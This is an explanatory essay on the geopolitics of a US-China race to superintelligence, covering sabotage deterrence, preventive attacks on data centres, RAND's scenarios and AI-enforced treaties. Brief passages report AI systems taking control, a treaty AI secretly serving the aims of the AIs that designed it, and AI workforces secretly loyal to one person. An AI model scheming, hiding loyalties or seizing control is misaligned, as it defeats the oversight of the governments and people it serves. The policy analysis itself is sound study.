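Stopping a project is harder than damaging it. Abecassis expects developers to restore an earlier version of a damaged model and continue. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium-enrichment programme, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing, though more slowly.

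In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND repeats objections he first made with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also note that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack, so each would have a reason to hurry.

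Hendrycks and Khoja think an attack can be worth threatening even if it wouldn't end the project. A developer that fears sabotage has to divert money and staff from research to protection. It may also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as recursion, in which AI systems autonomously develop better AI.

How much a delay matters depends on the gap between the rivals. If the United States is six months ahead, sabotage that sets American projects back six months brings China level, provided Washington does not sabotage Chinese projects in return. A country three years behind, as Russia might be, would gain very little from the same attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer outright war once it had lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

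### Whether a limited attack would stay limited

A government that tries to disable one data centre may start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Washington could also promise massive retaliation in advance. China's leaders might then choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and the Americans, expecting this, would not take China's threat of sabotage seriously.

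The less effective sabotage is, the more dangerous the threat has to be to deter a rival. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm that even success wouldn't be worth it. If sabotage only delays superintelligence, denial may not deter a country that expects to either rule the world or be ruled. Its rival would then have to threaten to punish it by attacking targets unrelated to AI.

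Both sides would also make mistakes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predicted that each country would watch the other's research almost to the point of paranoia, which they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They consider a bid for total dominance an act of aggression and sabotaging it a form of self-defence. They also expect attitudes to change, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

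They are right that a race without agreed rules is dangerous too, but their ladder has a weakness. The lower steps are supposed to warn the rival, while covert sabotage works best if the victim takes it for an accident. A developer whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, or an AI agent, and never learn that Beijing meant the failure as a warning. If the attacker admits responsibility, the victim's government comes under pressure to respond. The attacker could explain itself privately through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create, though the two governments intended it for accidents.

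### Why a country that is falling behind might strike

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why countries sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger can sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may fight now, while it still has a chance of winning.

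War can start even if each side understands the other correctly. Better intelligence and more frequent talks can prevent a war that starts from a false alarm, but they do not bind either side to its promises.

AI could make the commitment problem unusually severe. A rising industrial power gains strength over decades, and even once it is dominant, other countries can form alliances or impose sanctions against it. AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage within months and put it beyond such pressure. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say beforehand that would bind it afterwards. He mentions the possibility of designing an AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, much as Forethought proposes for America's allies, but he thinks Washington may not want to restrict itself that much.

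Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) partly addresses the risk that one side will break its promises. As long as each side can disable the other's AI project, neither becomes strong enough to break its promises safely. This stops working once one side expects to lose the ability to disable its rival's project.

### A worked example: attack or wait

In this hypothetical example, a government counts domination by its rival and a major war as losses of 100 each. Half of its analysts put the chance that the rival will dominate the country at 70% and the other half put it at 20%, so the government uses the average, 45%.

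An attack has a 50% chance of ending the rival's project for good and a 20% chance of starting a major war. If the project survives, the danger of domination is the same as before. Attacking now therefore carries an expected loss of 20 from the risk of war plus half of 45 from the remaining danger of domination, or 42.5. This is slightly better for the government than never attacking, which has an expected loss of 45.

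It could also wait until it knows which analysts are right.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never attack | 45 |
| Attack now | 42.5 |
| Wait for better evidence, if a later attack would work just as often | 37.5 |
| Wait for better evidence, if a later attack would work only a quarter of the time | 45 |

If a later attack would work just as well, the government does best to wait and attack only if the danger turns out to be 70%. But if the rival is moving its computers somewhere safer, waiting gains nothing, because by the time the government knew the danger was 70%, the expected loss would be 72.5 from attacking and 70 from doing nothing. So the government attacks now, even though half its analysts reject the evidence.

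Uncertainty therefore gives a government reason to wait while it can still attack later, but to attack soon if that chance is about to disappear. The most dangerous time is while its rival is hardening its data centres. If they were already so well protected that an attack now would work only a quarter of the time, the expected loss from attacking would be about 54, and the government would leave them alone.

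Small changes reverse the decision. If a nuclear war were twice as bad as domination, the expected harm from attacking would be 62.5. A promise from the leader that lowered the average danger from 45% to just under 40% would be enough to make waiting the better choice, so the promise could be imperfect and still prevent this war.

### How likely a preventive attack is

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, though the risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, summarized the paper as finding that the race makes war more likely if people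 believe in powerful AI.

To launch an attack, leaders would have to be confident that AGI was close, that it would bring a large and lasting military advantage, that an attack would prevent this, and that the resulting war would be less terrible than the alternative. Few leaders act as though they believe all of this. Mazarr finds that American officials assume the United States is ahead and will stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

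The history of nuclear programmes also gives reason for caution. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Countries have since bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but unlike China and the United States today, none of those three had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a country was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This makes the leader the more likely attacker, whereas Amadori and colleagues expect the laggard to attack. One plausible reason for the leader to attack first is that it already has AGI and knows what the technology can do, while its rival has to act on a forecast. The leader may also have new weapons that make an attack more likely to succeed.

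Some people in Washington are already discussing such an attack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. Stokes wrote that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres behind it, perhaps even before China had AGI. His proposal covers one contingency and doesn't show that any official plans to act on it. But Chinese planners can read it, which gives them a reason to disperse or protect their data centres now.

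Attacks on data centres are also no longer unthinkable. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because the two sides were already fighting, the attacks are weak evidence of how a war over AI would start, but they show that a country can suffer for hosting American computers. If China wanted to slow American AI without striking American soil, it might attack data centres in such a country, whose government has no say in how fast American companies develop AI.

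### Protecting projects so that attacks fail

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because promises alone will not create enough trust, he also wants the United States to watch Chinese progress closely, keep up with it, and protect its own AI industry by dispersing and hardening it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without slowing American progress.

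Mazarr bases this on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side absolute power. If so, neither side needs to attack, and sturdy data centres make attacking even less tempting. If progress instead comes in a sudden jump, those data centres protect a project that is about to produce a decisive advantage. Anthropic's doubled pace is faster than many people expected, but it does not settle which will happen, because a steady acceleration can still be gradual enough for rivals to keep up.

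Resilience also doesn't slow the race, and the worked example suggests that moving to it is risky. Governments could reduce that risk by protecting data centres early, before anyone is close to a decisive advantage, or by announcing the work and letting the other side keep pace.

### Both an off-ramp and a cause of war

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows the race.

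Delaney's numbers also imply about a 17% chance that China carries out such an attack and the United States does not back down. That would be a direct confrontation between nuclear powers, though not necessarily a war, since Washington might simply continue its research in safer places. His estimates are personal judgements. They are compatible with RAND's finding that war is unlikely, because he counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as open war.

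The threat could therefore provide an off-ramp or cause a war, depending largely on whether the threatened country can comply. If the United States stopped a dangerous project but could not prove it, China might attack anyway, and Washington would have little reason to stop. China would also have to hold back its own research, since no American president would accept a pause that let China overtake the United States. So both governments need an agreed limit and a way to verify it, which is most of what a treaty would contain. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a temporary arrangement that leads to a treaty, which the threat could then help enforce.

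Either government could state its red lines now, and the leader could offer inspections before its rival feels desperate. A middle power could help by developing ways to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets. These steps should come before the automated-research stage is far advanced, because once one side believes that its rival is months from a decisive advantage and will soon be out of reach, the threat gives it a reason to attack immediately.

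## If one side pulls ahead: domination, balance or a binding settlement

Sabotage and diplomacy may both fail to hold back the leading country. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible outcomes, sorted by how many actors develop AGI and who gains power from it.

| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
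|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: allies share AGI and keep chips from their rivals | The New '90s: the United States has no equal |
| America's rivals | Cold War 2: China draws level | Authoritarian Advantage: AGI suits centralised rule, and China's influence spreads |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier: companies, criminals and small states all have AGI | The AGI Coup: AI systems take control |
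| Nobody, because development stops | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a treaty | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China takes drastic action to avoid falling behind |

The team interviewed 26 specialists and chose outcomes for their impact, not their likelihood. Most of the specialists were AI experts, so the scenarios may give too little weight to politics. Cold War 2 ends in a draw, but it counts as a gain for America's rivals because the United States starts ahead. Pavel and colleagues also considered an outcome in which both powers gain at everyone else's expense. That outcome may matter most to most countries, but the team did not give it its own row.

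### Two endings: a single winner and a draw

In The New '90s, AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so Washington controls its development instead of letting it spread. Other countries need over a year longer to build comparable AI and years longer to put it to use. American research in biology, materials and manufacturing speeds up, the armed forces benefit, and Washington decides who gets access.

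This ending requires the United States to make AI with little foreign help, stop its models from leaking and keep them under control. The first condition does not hold today because American companies still depend on foreign chip suppliers. Most estimates put their lead over Chinese companies at well under a year.

The scenario also assumes that rivals are too weak to challenge the United States. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China sees a similar American lead coming and may threaten to take Taiwan by force. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 rather than accept decline under American sanctions. Whether the lead ends in domination or war therefore depends partly on what China is still able and willing to do while the lead is growing.

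In Cold War 2, AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, but neither power manages to keep chips and research from the other. Their systems end up roughly equal, and the race continues with neither side dominant. Each tries to make other countries dependent on its own AI, and both deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines, which could start a war by mistake. They barely cooperate on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more openness and unofficial talks between experts could reduce the danger.

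### Would a lead be decisive?

Even a long lead is of limited use if the other side can still destroy the leading country's cities. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could make a disarming strike or a missile defence reliable enough to remove that threat.

North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal gives. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to force it to give up its weapons. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, conflict becomes more like an auction, in which a weaker country can outbid a stronger one by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

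Fearon also thinks a worried country could find new ways to deliver its weapons. It could hide submarines in a large lake, leave nuclear torpedoes on the seabed or smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory. He accepts that these measures would create new dangers.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He expects AI to be able to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes and mobile missile launchers, laser satellites that see up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow whatever the satellites find. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the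 strike. More accurate warheads could also be much smaller, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders less reluctant to attack.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the advantage shifts to the defender.

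Pimpale's own evidence suggests a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, production accounts for 31% to 51% of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the interceptor would still cost about $3 million to $5 million. To reach a tenth of the original price, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale points out that production includes a lot of engineering, and some satellite parts sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Costs could therefore fall a long way, but a tenfold cut looks ambitious without the advances in robotics that he leaves out of his forecast.

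Fearon's countermeasures have a weakness too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that countries generally take a very long time to modify their strategic defences, so a country might know how to protect its deterrent and still finish too late. But its rival would also need time, and nobody can launch tens of thousands of interceptors in secret. The country that is behind would probably see the danger while it could still bargain or attack.

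A lead in AI might not last long enough for any of this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a decisive advantage may depend on how far ahead the leader is rather than on reaching a particular level of capability. For example, a country with AI at level 30 might defeat one with AI at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level stops a determined major state.

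Theft closes the gap in models but not in computers or factories. A country with a fifth of the leader's compute could run about a fifth as many copies of the stolen model, and would immediately start falling behind again. Espionage therefore protects a country better against a rival's sudden software breakthrough than against a rival that also has far more industry.

A decisive lead is still possible. But unless AI provides a much quicker way to disarm a nuclear power, there will probably be a period when one country is clearly ahead and others can still resist. Any settlement the others can rely on has to start in that period.

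### Why a winner's promise is hard to believe

A leader could promise not to use its strength against anyone, but nobody could make it keep its word once it had won. This is the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war.

Suppose a leader values domination at 100, a settlement that shares power at 60, and a disaster (war or loss of control) at 0. If continuing the race carries a 50% risk of disaster, racing is worth 50 on average, so the leader does better to settle. If the remaining risk falls to 10%, racing is worth 90. Once the leader has safely won, it has no selfish reason to settle. With these invented numbers, the leader has to bind itself to a settlement while it still sees more than a 40% chance of disaster ahead.

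This partly answers Pimpale's objection that a leader has no incentive to sign a treaty from which only the laggard gains. A leader also gains from a treaty if it fears being attacked or losing control of its own AI. But many governments would put those risks below 40%, and they may become more confident as they get closer to winning.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of promise the leader could make. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leader gives up much of its advantage, either by not developing the technology or by sharing it. Under a sovereignty guarantee, which is less demanding, the leader keeps developing AI but promises, for example, not to build anything that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.

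Leaders would much prefer the second kind, but it protects the laggard only against weapons people can already foresee. By the time someone invents a weapon nobody foresaw, the laggard may be too far behind to object.

A government may not want the ability to bind itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that if the United States could make credible commitments about its AI, adversaries might find it easier to coerce the country into making particular commitments. The United States would therefore need a way to limit its commitments to reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

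### What could make the promise hold

One approach is to share control of the compute. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay about how the race could end, imagines the nuclear-armed states moving all frontier AI development into a single complex of data centres. They inspect it together, so no member can pull ahead without the others noticing, and eventually build a superintelligence that serves all their governments.

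The country hosting the complex could seize it, though. The members could choose a small neutral host, which would be less able to defend what it had seized. They could also divide the chips among several countries, so that no host had enough to win alone. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about such projects. Some wanted a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, while others thought the United States should try to keep a permanent lead with trusted partners.

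A leader could also give other countries something it cannot easily take back, such as chips installed on their territory. Unlike a promise to share AI after winning, these would not depend on the leader's goodwill. A copy of today's best model would be a weaker guarantee because it would soon be out of date. As in Forethought's plan for allies, other countries will get the best terms while the leader still needs their supplies or fears their sabotage.

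Divided authority inside the leading country would make it harder for its government to break a promise. Suppose five independent bodies, such as a legislature, a court and several AI companies, must all approve before the government can use its AI against another country. If each is 50% likely to approve, the chance that all five do is about 3%. If one party controls them all, or all five rely on the same AI for advice, the chance could be close to 50%.

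AI could also remove an older check on leaders, who have always needed soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a head of state or company executive might instead create an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person. A foreign government would then have little reason to trust the country's constitution.

AI companies could help now by letting outsiders check their models for hidden loyalties. *Demonstrating Restraint* also suggests writing respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. This would strengthen a promise only if the model followed the document, which current training does not guarantee, and the government could not order a different version.

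Dividing power also makes promises harder to make. A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make an informal commitment much faster, but the next president can drop it just as quickly.

### A treaty that AI enforces

The most ambitious proposal is to let AI enforce the settlement. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes one path in which no country ever gains a decisive advantage. The leading powers threaten to sabotage one another's projects, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and stay close to equal. Each can still hurt the others, so each has a say in the terms. They eventually sign a treaty, verify that superintelligent AI systems will comply with it, and have those systems enforce it. The treaty ensures that no country can ever take over a large share of the others.

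Under an ordinary treaty, inspectors report violations and governments decide how to respond. An AI enforcer could act by itself, for instance by refusing to design a forbidden weapon or by shutting down the data centre where someone was working on one. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might allow countries to make binding commitments, which a later government could not break just by changing its mind.

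The parties would have to check three things:

- Every site runs the same AI. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. This is fairly easy if they can trust the hardware.
- The AI will keep the treaty in situations that nobody has tested. Researchers cannot yet show this for any advanced model.
- Nobody is building a stronger AI that could defeat the enforcer. This requires limits on research and compute much like those in MIRI's draft treaty.

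Because of the third check, governments would still have to inspect one another, at least until an AI enforcer could do it for them. A mistake in the second check would be the hardest to correct. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the treaty's AI serves the aims of the AI systems that designed it. The parties could keep the power to switch the enforcer off by unanimous agreement, but a country that could bully the others into agreeing could then escape the treaty.

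RAND's Corked Bottle describes a settlement without a reliable enforcer. A serious AI accident leads to a treaty with international monitoring of data centres, but the inspections have gaps and both great powers secretly continue some development. Each watches the other for sudden scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth. Either could abandon the treaty at any time, but it slows both significantly and gives them more time to find a better arrangement.

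### Is a rival safer than a winner?

If nobody can yet make a winner's promise binding, it may be safer for neither side to win. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, makes this case. It puts the gap between American and Chinese AI at seven months, or 2.7% in model performance, and argues that this near-parity is good. Neither power would accept rules that the other dictated, so a global agreement probably needs two strong parties. The article notes that a country has used nuclear weapons in war only when no other country had them. Once the Soviet Union caught up, it and the United States deterred each other and helped build a system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

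The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that deterrence does not require equality. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but both sides held back because each could do the other terrible harm. If Fearon is right that deterrents will survive, a country can likewise fall some way behind in AI and still have a say in the rules. But a seven-month gap could become dangerous, if Pimpale is right, once the leader's AI starts to improve much faster.

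Rivalry also protects countries outside the contest, which can play one power off against the other. A single winner would not end the danger. *Against racing to AGI* argues that solving technical alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks it considers. People could still misuse AI that does what they want.

The main objection to rivalry is that its risks add up. Suppose a lasting contest carries a 2% chance each year of a catastrophic war or loss of control, while letting one side win carries a one-time risk of 30%. Rivalry is safer for about 17 years, but then its cumulative risk passes 30%, and it reaches 64% by year 50. The numbers are invented, but any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to more than a one-time risk below 100%. A balance of power is therefore much more attractive as a period for negotiating than as a permanent arrangement.

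In *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the author estimates that the leading project is twice as likely to try for domination as for a balance. The paper puts the chance of humanity being destroyed or permanently powerless at 75% if the project tries for domination and 25% if it tries for a balance. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance of domination, a 25% chance of a lasting balance and a 58% chance of catastrophe.

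These estimates probably overstate how much a government could gain by choosing balance. Countries may be more likely to cooperate if AI is progressing slowly or is easy to control, and those conditions would make the world safer anyway. The definition of catastrophe behind the estimates also leaves out a nuclear war that humanity survives, which is one of the main dangers of continued rivalry.

### Stability without consent

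An order that nobody can overturn is stable, whether or not people accept it. In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage, AI surveillance lets governments identify dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. A dominant power with such tools might face no wars or uprisings for centuries. A better test of a settlement than stability is whether other countries would have agreed to it while they could still refuse.

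Some of the shared outcomes would fail this test too. A superintelligence that served the governments of the nine nuclear-armed states would represent, at most, slightly less than half of the world's people. Brazil, Indonesia, Japan and Nigeria would have no say. Many citizens of the nine states would have no say either, because some of those governments do not answer to their voters.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* also describes a winner that uses its superintelligence to give up its power and let everyone have a roughly equal say in the future. This outcome might be fairer than any treaty among nuclear powers, but it depends entirely on who wins and whether they control their AI.

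A treaty against conquest would protect countries from one another, but it could also leave people with whatever government they had when it took effect. To make the treaty acceptable to more people, the parties could guarantee every country access to the benefits of AI, give states without nuclear weapons a vote, and let members change the terms later. Middle powers would have to win these conditions before the treaty takes effect, because an AI built to keep the original terms might treat a later attempt to change them as a violation.
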